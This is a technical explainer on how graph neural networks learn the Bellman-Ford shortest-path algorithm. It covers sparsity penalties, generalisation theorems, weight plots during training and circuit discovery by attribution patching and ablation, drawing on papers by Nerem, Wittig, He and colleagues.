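These figures also resolve an inconsistency in the preprint. The theorem gives the error as $n\epsilon$, but the proof in the appendix ends with $2n\epsilon$. The extra factor of 2 appears because the proof divides by 1 instead of by the actual differences in length. Dividing by the actual differences puts every product within $n\epsilon$ of 1, so the theorem's smaller bound is correct.

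If the products are close to 1, the network is accurate on any graph, regardless of its number of nodes and edges. The network's output at a node is the smallest total over all routes of $K$ steps that end there, with each term in a total multiplied by one of the products. If every product is within 5% of 1, every total is within 5% of its route's true length, so the output is within 5% of the length of the shortest such route.

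### What the theorem certifies

The proof also shows that after step $k$ every node holds the Bellman-Ford estimate for round $k$, multiplied by a factor that all nodes share, up to the same relative error. So in this case a low loss on small graphs is evidence that the network computes the algorithm's intermediate results as well as its final answers.

One can also check whether a given network qualifies, because the global minimum of the loss is known here, unlike for most neural networks. It is $\eta(mL + mK + K)$, or $10\eta$ in the example. One counts the network's non-zero parameters, measures its error on the training graphs, and compares the resulting loss with this minimum.

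A network can compute Bellman-Ford exactly and still have too high a loss for the theorem to apply. For example, if it uses two copies of a hidden unit where one would do, it has more than ten non-zero parameters, which puts its loss too far above the minimum. A leftover weight of 0.000001 has the same effect, although it hardly changes any output. The L0 loss is also impractical for training, because gradient descent adjusts weights by small amounts and the L0 count doesn't respond to small changes. Nerem and colleagues therefore trained their networks with an L1 penalty and used the L0 loss as a check afterwards.

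### A guarantee that leaves the weights open

Wittig and colleagues prove a much more general result, which covers many algorithms but gives little information about the weights. It applies to Lipschitz functions, whose outputs for any two inputs differ by at most a fixed constant times the distance between those inputs. For graphs, this distance must measure how different two nodes' surroundings are. Wittig and colleagues construct such measures for networks that aggregate by minimum, maximum, mean or a normalised sum. For any distance $r$ under these measures, there is a finite set of examples such that every permitted input, from a graph of any size, is within $r$ of at least one of them.

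With such a set as training data, the proof compares any new input with the nearest training input, which is at most $r$ away. The correct answers for the two inputs can't differ much, because the algorithm is Lipschitz with some constant $B$. The network's outputs can't differ much either if its own Lipschitz constant is limited. A low training loss keeps the error at the training input small, so the error at the new input is small too. To limit the network's constant, the loss includes a penalty on an upper bound computed from the weights, for instance by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. For a maximum error of $\epsilon$, Wittig and colleagues choose $r = \epsilon/(6(1+B))$. With $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, every input must be within about 0.008 of a training example.

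This applies to a fixed number of Bellman-Ford rounds. It also applies to PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them, and to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, as long as the number of items stays bounded. (The abstract that Wittig and colleagues have on the ICML conference site calls their conditions necessary for learning. The theorem shows that they are sufficient.)

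The result is too general to identify a mechanism. It uses only one number from the weights, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Two networks with quite different weights and intermediate values could both satisfy it, and nothing in the proof requires either of them to add a distance to an edge length at any particular place. This may not matter to a user who only wants correct distances, but someone who wants to know what procedure the network learned would still need to examine the weights. The theorem also doesn't construct the training set, and Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that finding one may take a lot of computation.

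They also prove that a standard network can't approximate shortest-path distances unless the source is marked. On a ring with equal edge lengths, for example, all nodes have identical surroundings and so get identical vectors. Marking the source solves this, and Bellman-Ford's starting values already mark it by giving the source 0 and all other nodes the placeholder. A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all nodes. A network with one marked node can't approximate that length, but an architecture that marks every node in turn can. In their experiments on random graphs of 64 nodes, the standard network had a test error of 0.9725, against 0.0035 for a network with a marked source.

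Plain sums raise a different obstacle, because a network that sums over neighbours can count them exactly. In graphs where every node is joined to every other, that count grows without limit as the graphs get larger. For the count to be Lipschitz, such graphs of different sizes must all be at least some fixed distance apart, so no finite training set can come close to all of them. The general theorem therefore doesn't apply, though such a task might still be learnable in some other way.

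### An L1 penalty and K + 1 paths

Wittig and colleagues also prove a result about the weights for Bellman-Ford itself. Their Theorem 16 replaces the L0 penalty with a form of L1 penalty, which can be used with gradient descent, and it needs only $K+1$ training paths. Each path has $K$ edges and is described by $K+1$ numbers: the starting value at its first node and the $K$ edge lengths. One of these numbers is $x$ and the others are 0. Only the last node counts towards the loss, and its correct value is always $x$.

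The penalty counts a weight once for each of the $K+1$ numbers that pass through it on the way to the output. In the five-parameter network, the starting value passes through $p$ and $r$, and the edge length through $q$ and $r$, so the penalty on the weights is $p + q + 2r$. With $p = q = 1/r$ this is $2/r + 2r$, which is smallest when all three weights are 1. The extra counting therefore removes the ordinary L1 penalty's preference for weights that differ from the textbook ones. Duplicating a unit also raises the penalty, because the incoming weights then appear twice. For two rounds and $m = 2$, the best solution has the same ten weights as under the L0 penalty, but each equals 1, and they are counted 20 times in total.

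The theorem assumes exactly $K$ layers and messages with a single entry. If the loss is within $\epsilon \le 1/2$ of its global minimum, then for every graph

$$|h_v - d_v| \le \epsilon\,(d_v + 1).$$

The restriction to one entry rules out layers that add up separate minimums from different neighbours. Wittig and colleagues conjecture that adding one specially designed training graph would make this restriction unnecessary.

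The other conditions are much stricter. The penalty constant must satisfy $\eta \ge 2K e^{m(K^2 + 3K)}$, and the length $x$ must be at least $4mKn\eta$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For $K = 2$ and $m = 2$, the exponent is 2 · (4 + 6) = 20, so $\eta$ must be at least $4e^{20}$, or about 1.9 billion. The table gives the smallest allowed values when the training set contains only the $K+1$ paths.

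| Rounds $K$ | Rows $m$ | Smallest $\eta$ | Smallest $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 109 | 870 |
| 2 | 1 | 88,000 | 2.1 million |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 billion | 93 billion |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |

In the third row, the minimum loss is $20\eta$, or about 39 billion, and the theorem requires a network's loss to be within 0.5 of that minimum. Single-precision numbers of that size are 4,096 apart, so that format is not precise enough to check whether the condition holds.

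The huge constant is needed to rule out a shortcut. Since the correct answer is $x$ on every training path, a network could fit them all by producing $x$ from its biases and ignoring the graph. A large bias would incur a large penalty, but a small bias followed by large weights might incur a smaller one. The proof can only bound this amplification by $e^{m(K^2+3K)}$, so it sets the penalty on a bias above that. Wittig and colleagues describe how to avoid the exponential, either by training a network without biases or by including the paths twice, with lengths $x$ and $2x$, so that a constant output can't be right for both.

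Their experiments used much smaller penalties. They trained networks with two and three layers on two and three rounds, and the test error did not grow from graphs of 64 nodes to graphs of 1,024. With $\eta = 0.1$, their weighted penalty had the lowest error of the penalties compared, averaged over three training runs.

| Penalty | Test error, 64 nodes | Test error, 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted L1 | 0.0032 | 0.0033 |
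| Ordinary L1 | 0.0061 | 0.0056 |
| L2 (sum of squares) | 0.0336 | 0.0369 |

The spread of the L2 results across runs was larger than their average. Theorem 16 doesn't explain these low errors, because $\eta = 0.1$ is far below what it requires for any number of rounds. The version of the theorem without biases has no such lower limit on $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $K = 2$, $m = 2$ and three paths, it would need an $x$ of only 4.8.

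## Plotting weights and biases layer by layer during training

The proofs do not establish whether gradient descent reaches the weights they describe, which Wittig and colleagues list as a limitation. To investigate this, Nerem and colleagues trained several min-aggregation networks, with and without a sparsity penalty, and plotted a summary of each layer's weights and biases at every training step.

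### Three groups of curves for each layer

The summaries apply to a layer whose message and update functions have one row of units each. In the message function, entry $k$ gives weight $p_{kj}$ to entry $j$ of the neighbour's vector and weight $q_k$ to the edge length, and its bias is $b_k$. In the update function, output $i$ gives weight $r_{ik}$ to message entry $k$ and weight $s_{ij}$ to entry $j$ of the node's own old vector, and its bias is $c_i$. The layer computes

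$$m_k = \min_{u \in N(v)} \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j p_{kj}\, h_{u,j} + q_k\, w_{uv} + b_k\Big), \qquad h_{v,i}^{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k r_{ik}\, m_k + \sum_j s_{ij}\, h_{v,j} + c_i\Big)$$

At each training step, Nerem and colleagues take the current weights and draw three groups of numbers:

- the node summary, which contains every product $r_{ik}\, p_{kj}$ and every weight $s_{ij}$;
- the edge summary, which contains every product $r_{ik}\, q_k$;
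- the biases $b_k$ and $c_i$, one by one.

(The formulas printed in the appendix have slips in the indices and put the biases outside the ReLU. The versions here follow the paper's own definition of the network.)

The products are the effective weights, which stay the same when a unit is rescaled. They also hide leftovers that have no influence on the output. Take a layer with three message entries, no biases and no weight on the old vector:

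| Entry | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Node product | Edge product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

A plot of the raw weights would have six non-zero curves, none of them at 1. In the plot of the products, one node curve and one edge curve are at 1 and all the others are at 0, so the Bellman-Ford update is easy to recognise.

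A layer with 64 hidden units that reads and outputs one number per node has 65 node curves, 64 edge curves and 65 bias curves. If it has learned the sparsest form of the update, one node curve and one edge curve end at 1, both from the same entry $k$, and the other 192 curves end at 0. With two layers, the surviving values depend on the free scale factor $a$ between the layers:

| Network | Layer 1, node | Layer 1, edge | Layer 2, node | Layer 2, edge |
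|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one round | 1 | 1 | | |
| Two layers, one round | $a$ | $a$ | $1/a$ | none |
| Two layers, two rounds | $a$ | $a$ | $1/a$ | 1 |

In the network with two layers and one round, the remaining $1/a$ must be the weight $s$ on the node's own old value, because passing values through the minimum instead would give each node the smallest value around it. The network would be equally exact if the first layer passed the values on and the second did the update, but Nerem and colleagues describe only the reverse order.

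An L1 penalty favours a particular value of $a$, which the algorithm leaves free. With two layers and two rounds, suppose the fit is perfect and each layer has one surviving route. The first layer has two input weights of $a/r$ and an output weight of $r$, so its absolute weights add up to $2a/r + r$, which is at least $2\sqrt{2a}$. The same calculation gives a minimum of $2\sqrt{1 + 1/a}$ for the second layer. The sum of these two minimums is smallest at $a \approx 0.57$. The penalty therefore pulls the first layer's two curves towards 0.57 and the second layer's node curve towards 1.77, so a reader who expected 1 everywhere would mistake a correct network for a faulty one.

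### The trained networks

Nerem and colleagues trained all the networks with AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001. The loss was the mean squared error, plus an L1 term for the penalised networks. For one round of Bellman-Ford, the training graphs were short paths with one or two edges. For two rounds, they used the graphs from their theorem and added four three-node paths at the start of the algorithm and four five-node paths after two rounds, because these helped training converge.

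The test set had 200 graphs: rings of three and four nodes, complete graphs (in which every pair of nodes has an edge) with up to 200 nodes, and random graphs in which each pair has an edge with probability 0.5. The test error at a node is $|1 - d_v/h_v|$, where $d_v$ is the correct value and $h_v$ is the output. The printed formula sums this error over a graph's nodes without dividing by the number of nodes. But the reported figures are almost certainly averages, because after six rounds they less than double between graphs of 100 and 1,000 nodes, while a sum would grow roughly tenfold.

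The five-parameter network needed no penalty. Its products $rp$ and $rq$ converged to 1, its combined bias $r b_1 + b_2$ converged to 0, and its test error fell to 0.0018. It has no spare units, so the training graphs alone pin down these three quantities. In the wider networks they don't, and the penalty made a large difference:

| Network | Rounds | Test error with L1 penalty | Test error without |
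|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 64 hidden units | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.212 |
| Two layers | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0312 |
| Two layers | 2 | 0.006 | 0.288 |

The one-layer pair is the clearest comparison. Both networks reached a training error of 0.002, yet one had about 2,650 times the test error of the other. In the weight plots, only the penalised network approached the pattern of one node value and one edge value near 1 with biases near 0. The two-layer networks differed in the same way.

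The last row of the table may be unreliable because the preprint gives the same figures, 0.006 and 0.288, for two different networks. In the main experiment, the first layer passes eight numbers per node to the second, while in a variant in the appendix it passes only one. The two networks are unlikely to agree on both figures, so one caption probably repeats the other.

Nerem and colleagues also tested the main networks on sparse random graphs whose nodes have five neighbours on average. They ran each network once, for two rounds of Bellman-Ford, and then three times in a row, for six rounds, feeding each output back in as the next input.

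| Nodes | Penalty, run once | Penalty, run three times | No penalty, run once | No penalty, run three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0022 | 0.0202 | 0.0617 |
| 500 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 | 0.0242 | 0.0881 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 | 0.0183 | 0.0951 |

When run once, neither network did noticeably worse on larger graphs. Over three runs, the penalised network's error stayed below half a percent, while the unpenalised network's error tripled on the smallest graphs and grew fivefold on the largest. An error of 2% per run compounds to about 6% over three runs, which matches the result for 100 nodes but not the 9.5% for 1,000. Wittig and colleagues found similar stability in their own sparse two-layer network. Its error on a mixed set of 64-node graphs was 0.0032 after one run and 0.0040 after two runs (four rounds).

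The other networks complicate the picture. These are their errors on sparse graphs of 1,000 nodes:

| Network | Penalty, run once | Penalty, run three times | No penalty, run once | No penalty, run three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one round | 0.00006 | 0.00011 | 0.0071 | 0.0290 |
| Two layers, one round | 0.0021 | 0.0015 | 0.0558 | 0.0072 |
| Two layers, two rounds, one number between layers | 0.0180 | 0.0199 | 0.0308 | 0.0367 |

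In the second row, repetition reduced the unpenalised network's error to about an eighth, although the caption says that the errors of unpenalised networks increase significantly. In the third row, the penalty reduced the error of a single run by less than half, and the penalised network was still off by almost 2%, even though Nerem and colleagues describe its weights as converging to the sparse form. Networks with readable weights were usually more accurate in these experiments, but by widely varying amounts.

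### Whether the unpenalised networks learned the algorithm

A network that implements Bellman-Ford exactly has zero test error, even if its units are split, its layers are rescaled or its biases cancel each other out. These unpenalised networks have test errors of 21% and 29%, so they can't be computing the exact algorithm in a form that the plot doesn't show.

The unpenalised networks might still compute the algorithm approximately. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) distinguish how well a learned algorithm performs (its effectiveness) from how closely its internal workings resemble the original (its faithfulness). They set the weights of graph neural networks directly from an algorithm and observe that these weights are sparse, whereas learned solutions are often dense. One of their hypotheses is that training has trouble finding the sparse solutions because dense, slightly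 worse ones are far more common. If so, the unpenalised networks stopped at one of the many dense solutions that fit a few small paths.

A dense solution can be close to Bellman-Ford or far from it, and the plots don't show which. A layer with 64 identical units, each with a node product and an edge product of 1/64 (about 0.0156), performs the update exactly, but all 128 curves lie close to zero on an axis that runs to 1. If every product were 0.0163 instead, all distances would come out 4% too long, and the plot would look the same. The difference is clear when the products are added up, because the node products and the edge products each sum to 1 in the first layer and 1.04 in the second. This sum is only valid for units that weight the estimate and the edge length in the same proportion, because other units may take their minimums from different neighbours.

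The pattern of errors is some evidence that the one-layer network is not just a miscalibrated Bellman-Ford. If every factor were within a few percent of its correct value, the network's output would be within a few percent on every graph. Its error was below 1% on sparse graphs but 21% on the test set, which contains many dense ones.

Part of that gap may come from which nodes the error counts. One round on a sparse graph of 1,000 nodes reaches only about five nodes besides the source, so the correct value for every other node is still the placeholder. The printed error formula includes all nodes. If the calculation did too, the low errors on sparse graphs mostly measure whether the network passes the placeholder on unchanged. The version by He and colleagues avoids this by counting only nodes within two edges of the source. But the one-layer network's error was still only 3.2% after three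 rounds on sparse graphs of 100 nodes, when most nodes hold real distances.

Another possibility is that different message entries select different neighbours. On the training paths, a node chooses among at most three candidates, itself included. In a complete graph of 200 nodes it chooses among 200, so entries with different proportions have many more chances to pick different neighbours. When they do, the layer combines an estimate from one neighbour with an edge length from another, which is a different procedure from Bellman-Ford rather than an imprecise version of it. This would explain the one-layer result, but not the two-layer network trained on one round, whose error was higher on sparse graphs (0.056) than on the test set (0.031). Nerem and colleagues attribute the higher test errors to the failure to reach the sparse configuration, which describes how the weights differ but not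 what the unpenalised networks compute.

### What products of weights miss

A product of weights describes a path through the layer only when every ReLU on that path is active. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) accounts for this by giving each path an activity, which is 1 if all its units are active and 0 otherwise. In matrix terms, the effective weight matrix of a ReLU network varies between data points, as *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) points out. The summaries of Nerem and colleagues leave out the activity and treat every path as active.

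The network that He and colleagues trained without zero-length links shows how misleading this can be. Up to scaling, it takes the minimum of the neighbours' best offer and the node's own estimate as

$$x_{\text{nbr}} - \text{ReLU}(x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}})$$

If the ReLU were always active, $x_{\text{nbr}}$ would cancel and leave $x_{\text{self}}$. Someone who added up the effective weights would conclude that the node ignores its neighbours and keeps its old value.

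In the sparsest exact solution, the ReLUs never receive negative inputs, so ignoring them doesn't change the output. But the products alone don't show that the weights are positive, since two negative weights also have a positive product. A low test error rules out negative pairs, and so does a plot of the individual weights.

Wittig and colleagues made plots of the second kind. They trained a two-layer network on two rounds for 160,000 steps with their weighted penalty and plotted the entries of each weight matrix. Most entries stayed at zero, and the few others became positive in every layer. The largest, in the first layer's message function, was 1.5. The biases converged to 0 in all the functions, so the researchers left them out of the figure. Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties gave a similar but less pronounced pattern. These plots establish the signs of the weights, but individual weights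 are harder to compare with the algorithm than products of weights are.

A plot of products can look right even when the surviving node curve and the surviving edge curve come from different message entries, in which case the layer takes two separate minimums. Readers can check for this only if curves from the same entry share a label or colour. Plots of individual biases can show errors where there are none. For example, biases of 3 and −1.5 that cancel exactly would look like two errors, but the combined bias, which Nerem and colleagues plotted for the five-parameter network, would be 0.

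They also smoothed the curves for the two-layer networks with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 20 training steps, so each plotted point is a weighted average drawn mostly from the 40 steps on either side of it. Over a run of thousands of steps, this hardly affects the overall shape, but it can make a weight that keeps jumping around zero look as if it had settled there. The end of each curve is also an average over the last training steps, not the final network's value.

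Depth inside the functions is a more serious obstacle. He and colleagues repeated the two-round experiment with two rows of units in each message and update function. A route from the source's estimate to an output of the first layer then passes through three sets of 64 units, so each output has 64³, or 262,144, possible routes, which is too many curves to inspect. Multiplying the matrices together gives a single number for each pair of input and output, but it adds up routes that may never be active at the same time.

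Building networks without ReLU can avoid this problem. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied layers that multiply weighted sums of the inputs together and apply no function like ReLU to each unit separately. The weights of such a layer describe it completely on every input, and they report competitive performance. But this changes the architecture, so it doesn't help with reading an existing ReLU network.

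### How the penalty changes the result

The plots are readable only for networks trained with a sparsity penalty, and training without the penalty produces different networks. The penalty favors the kind of weights that the plots can display, so a skeptic can object that the method finds Bellman-Ford where the experimenters have arranged for it to appear. The plots don't show how an ordinary, dense network finds shortest paths.

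The objection is right about dense networks, but the L1 penalty does not produce the algorithm by itself. Without training data, it would drive every weight to zero. Fitting the correct distances keeps some weights nonzero and produces the algorithm's values of 1, which the penalty barely changes. In the five-parameter network with zero biases, let both products equal $s$. On single edges of length 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average squared error is $30(1-s)^2$, and the smallest possible sum of absolute weights is $2\sqrt{2s}$. With the penalty constant of 0.001 that He and colleagues used, the combined loss is smallest at $s \approx 0.99998$. The penalty therefore mainly selects one of the many solutions that fit the training graphs, and that solution also happens to work on other graphs.

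Research on language models faces the same issue. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero. For simple tasks on Python code, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further by looking for an explanation of each surviving weight, without first choosing a task. But Gao and colleagues had to train new models, which are very inefficient to train and run, and making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability. They also report preliminary attempts to link a sparse model to an existing dense one so that the sparse model can help explain the dense one. The shortest-path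 experiments showed no such trade-off, since the penalised network was more accurate in every comparison. This is probably because the task has an exact solution with very few weights, while nobody knows of one for predicting text.

The strongest reason to accept the penalty is that the guarantee for deep networks depends on it. Anyone who wants a network that provably works on graphs of any size therefore has to look for a sparse one, even if nobody plots its weights. In the published version of their paper, Nerem and colleagues call the penalty "a tool for analyzing the role of algorithmic alignment", which is more modest than calling it a general account of what such networks learn.

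According to Nerem and colleagues, all the wide networks trained with the L1 penalty also met the theorem's condition on the L0 loss. Gradient descent with an L1 penalty tends to leave unused weights very close to zero but not exactly zero, so the L0 count reaches its minimum only if one treats all weights below some threshold as zero. The guarantee then covers the network with those weights deleted, so that network's training error has to be measured again.

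## Removing parts of the network to find the weights that matter

Plots of effective weights become unreadable once each message and update function has two layers of units. MINAR, a set of tools by He et al. for finding circuits in graph neural networks, still works in this case. It scores every connection in a trained network and builds a small circuit from the high-scoring ones. Two ablations then test the circuit. One deletes everything outside it, and the other deletes only the circuit.

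The approach comes from research on language models, where a connection usually joins two large components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In MINAR, each unit is a component, and each weight between two units is a connection. The main Bellman-Ford network has 18,240 connections, one for each entry in its weight matrices. Biases don't count as connections and get no score.

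### How a connection gets its score

The direct way to measure a connection's importance is to remove it, run the network again and see how much the output changes. That takes a separate run for each of the 18,240 connections. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) presented an estimate that takes less compute, called edge attribution patching. It needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each value inside the network).

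The first run uses a real input, and the second uses a corrupted input that lacks the information needed for the task. The score for a connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is the change in unit $i$ between the two runs, multiplied by the gradient at unit $j$. In a graph neural network, every unit has a separate value at each node of the graph, so one connection gets many scores. MINAR takes their mean:

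$$\text{score}_{ij}(G, G') = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j} \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi_v(G), \Phi_v(G')\big)$$

Here $V$ is the set of nodes, $z_i^{\,v}$ is the value of unit $i$ at node $v$ in the real graph $G$, and $z_i'^{\,v}$ is its value in the corrupted graph $G'$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the network's outputs $\Phi_v$ for the two graphs, and $\psi_j$ is unit $j$. The graphs differ only in the numbers attached to their nodes and edges, so each value in one run has a counterpart in the other.

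MINAR then averages the scores over all the graphs before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative scores can cancel. For example, a connection that scores 3 at half of the nodes and −3 at the other half ends up with 0.

(The printed formula leaves out the connection's own weight. That is correct for the language models, where a component's input is the plain sum of earlier outputs. A connection between two single units, however, passes on $W_{ij} z_i$, so the estimate needs $W_{ij}$ as a factor. Without it, a connection with weight 0 could get a high score. With it, the score also stays the same when a unit is rescaled.)

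For shortest paths, He and colleagues corrupt a graph by setting every edge length to 0 and swapping the starting values, so that the source holds the placeholder and every other node holds 0. On the four-node graph, S would start at 100 and A, B and C at 0. After one round of Bellman-Ford, all four nodes would hold 0, which gives no information about the real distances.

A score based on the gradient at a single point can miss a large effect. Suppose the output is $\text{ReLU}(z - 3)$, where $z$ is 2 on the real input and 10 on the corrupted one. The output changes from 0 to 7, but the gradient at $z = 2$ is 0, so the score is also 0. The same problem occurs with minimum aggregation, because a small change to a message that isn't the smallest doesn't change the result.

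Hanna and colleagues address this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the real input, a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. With the 20 points that He and colleagues use, the gradient in the example is 1 at 17 points and 0 at the other three, so the score is 8 · 17/20 = 6.8, close to the true change of 7. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this method as the state of the art among those that intervene on a network.

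The scores remain estimates. When Syed and colleagues compared the version without integrated gradients with real patching in a small language model, the two correlated only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$). He and colleagues also tried two simpler scores, which make sense only when a connection is a single weight:

| Score | What it measures | Smallest working Bellman-Ford circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | The size of the weight, whatever the input | 10 connections |
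| Weight gradient | How fast the loss changes with the weight | 12 connections |
| Attribution patching | Estimated effect of corrupting the connection, from one gradient | 10 connections |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | The same, from 20 gradients | 10 connections |

### Building the circuit from whole paths

Keeping only the highest-scoring connections can produce fragments, such as a unit that receives values but passes them to nothing. MINAR avoids this by adding complete paths. It takes the highest-scoring connection that isn't yet in the circuit, finds the path from an input to an output that runs through it and has the largest total score, and adds that whole path to the circuit. It repeats this procedure a chosen number of times, $K$. Because connections only run forwards, finding each path takes time proportional to the size of the network.

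This roughly follows path patching. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes path patching as changing values along one path while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

In the Bellman-Ford network, a path from a node's starting value to the final output has eight connections, one for each row of the four learned functions. Each of the two layers needs one more connection to bring in the edge lengths, so three paths are enough to form a complete circuit of ten connections.

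### Ten connections out of 18,240

The circuit that He and colleagues found has exactly these ten connections, the smallest number possible according to the theorem of Nerem and colleagues.

| Network | Connections | Relative test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 18,240 | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 10 | 0.0545 |
| Full network without the circuit | 18,230 | 21,871 |

The second row shows that the circuit is sufficient, meaning that it performs as well on its own as the full network does. The third row shows that it is also necessary, since the network fails without it.

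The exact size of the 21,871 figure means little, because the error formula divides the true distance by the network's output, so outputs close to 0 produce enormous errors. For a true distance of 5, an output of 0.0002 gives an error of 24,999, while an output of 50, which is ten times too large, gives only 0.9. The figure does show that some outputs fell close to 0 when the circuit was removed.

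The necessity test is also easy to pass in this network, because all distances travel along a single chain of eight connections and cutting any one of them stops the computation. A wrong circuit that included just one of the eight would pass the necessity test but fail the sufficiency test. A circuit that contained the whole network would trivially pass the sufficiency test. The result is convincing because a circuit of only ten connections passed both tests.

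A sufficient circuit matches the network's behaviour, but the network may be computing something other than the algorithm. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if ablating everything outside it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Saldyt and Kambhampati use the same word for how closely a network's internal workings resemble an algorithm.

Whether the ten connections carry out Bellman-Ford depends on their weights. Ablation makes these weights much easier to interpret, because the reader has to multiply along only three paths instead of hundreds of thousands. Deleting the other 18,230 connections lowers the error by only about 6%, so nearly all of the error must come from the ten weights and the biases, which therefore carry out Bellman-Ford slightly inaccurately.

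For the same reason, having the right number of connections doesn't guarantee that the theorem applies to a circuit. With two rounds and two rows, the theorem requires an average training error below about 0.0007 and every bias to be zero. The full network's mean squared training error was 0.0001, which corresponds to typical errors of about 0.01. The theorem doesn't apply unless deleting the other connections reduces the typical error more than tenfold.

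These test errors are not comparable with those of Nerem and colleagues, because He and colleagues used a different test set of 300 graphs, some of them trees, and left out nodes more than two edges from the source.

Ranking the weights by size identified the same circuit as the two attribution scores, even though it uses no inputs. This works because the L1 penalty pushes unused weights towards zero and discourages the rescalings that would make a weight's size arbitrary. The ablations confirm the choice of circuit. He and colleagues computed the attribution scores on the graphs that they later used to test the circuit, so those scores could have favoured connections that matter only on those graphs. Ranking by size cannot have this bias because it does not use those graphs, so its agreement with the scores helps to rule this out.

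The circuits from four more random starts did the same thing with different units, so runs have to be compared by each circuit's function rather than the position of its connections.

### The circuit at earlier stages of training

He and colleagues trained the network for 20,000 epochs, each of which was one pass over the training graphs. It performed well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, almost as soon as it fitted the training graphs. But the ten connections of the final circuit did not work on their own until about epoch 3,000. To see what the network used before then, He and colleagues extracted circuits from earlier stages:

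| Stage of training | Connections in the circuit | Relative test error of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| Epoch 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| Final circuit, present by epoch 3,000 | 10 | 0.0545 |

The test error hardly changed while the circuit shrank to a seventh of its size. This is almost the reverse of grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on new inputs long after it has fitted its training data. This network already performed well before its structure became simple. According to He and colleagues, the connections that disappear late in training in some other networks belong to separate circuits that memorised examples or used unreliable rules. In this network, the extra connections were part of the working circuit, and the penalty gradually concentrated the same computation in fewer units.

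A flat test error is therefore a poor signal for when to read the weights. Someone who stopped training at epoch 1,000 would find a circuit with 73 connections and might conclude that the network hadn't learned Bellman-Ford, when it could have been computing the update with several units sharing each step. The total L1 penalty is a better guide, since in this run it levelled off at about the time the final circuit appeared. In another network, trained on graphs without zero-length links, the smallest circuit appeared much later, around epoch 18,000.

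The drawback of waiting is that further training changes the network. The ten weights at epoch 3,000 don't prove how the network found distances at epoch 1,000, even if the outputs were similar. Explaining the earlier network would require working through its own 73 connections. Those 73 may not be the smallest set that would have worked at that stage, because MINAR doesn't search every combination and the theorem's count of ten applies only to the best possible weights.

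He and colleagues also conclude that, among networks with equally good test scores, one trained for longer under the penalty may be much easier to compress into a smaller network that behaves the same way.

### One network for seven tasks

The Bellman-Ford network is an unusually easy case because almost everything outside the circuit is close to zero. He and colleagues therefore also trained one network on seven tasks from CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms. Each task has its own input and output stage, but all seven share a two-layer core with 99,712 connections. The network applies this core repeatedly, and the core aggregates by taking a maximum. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes, the validation graphs 16 and the test graphs 80.

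| Task | What the algorithm finds | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | A route to every node with the fewest edges | 99.90% | 98.25% |
| Depth-first search | The routes of a search that follows each branch to its end | 70.73% | 36.42% |
| Dijkstra | Shortest paths | 93.37% | 81.50% |
| Bellman-Ford | Shortest paths | 93.75% | 82.55% |
| Prim | A minimum spanning tree | 81.15% | 48.18% |
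| Articulation points | Nodes whose removal splits the graph | 94.63% | 97.42% |
| Bridges | Edges whose removal splits the graph | 78.68% | 88.22% |

In the first five tasks the network chooses a predecessor for each node, so these percentages don't measure how accurately it computes distances. For depth-first search, almost two thirds of its choices were wrong on graphs of 80 nodes, so a circuit for that task can at best explain a procedure that often fails.

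To test a circuit, He and colleagues counted how many of the network's answers change when the circuit is deleted and when it runs alone. The circuit is more necessary if more answers change when it is deleted, and more sufficient if fewer change when it runs alone. (This description follows the explanation given with the results, which the printed formulas contradict by counting unchanged answers.) The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers that change without the circuit and the share that stay the same with only the circuit. Shares of 90% and 80% give 0.85, but 90% and 10% give only 0.18, so a circuit needs both properties to score well.

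The combined score doesn't account for circuit size. The full network would score very well as its own circuit, because keeping all of it changes no answers and deleting it changes most of them. He and colleagues therefore compared the methods at equal values of $K$, from 10 to 3,000.

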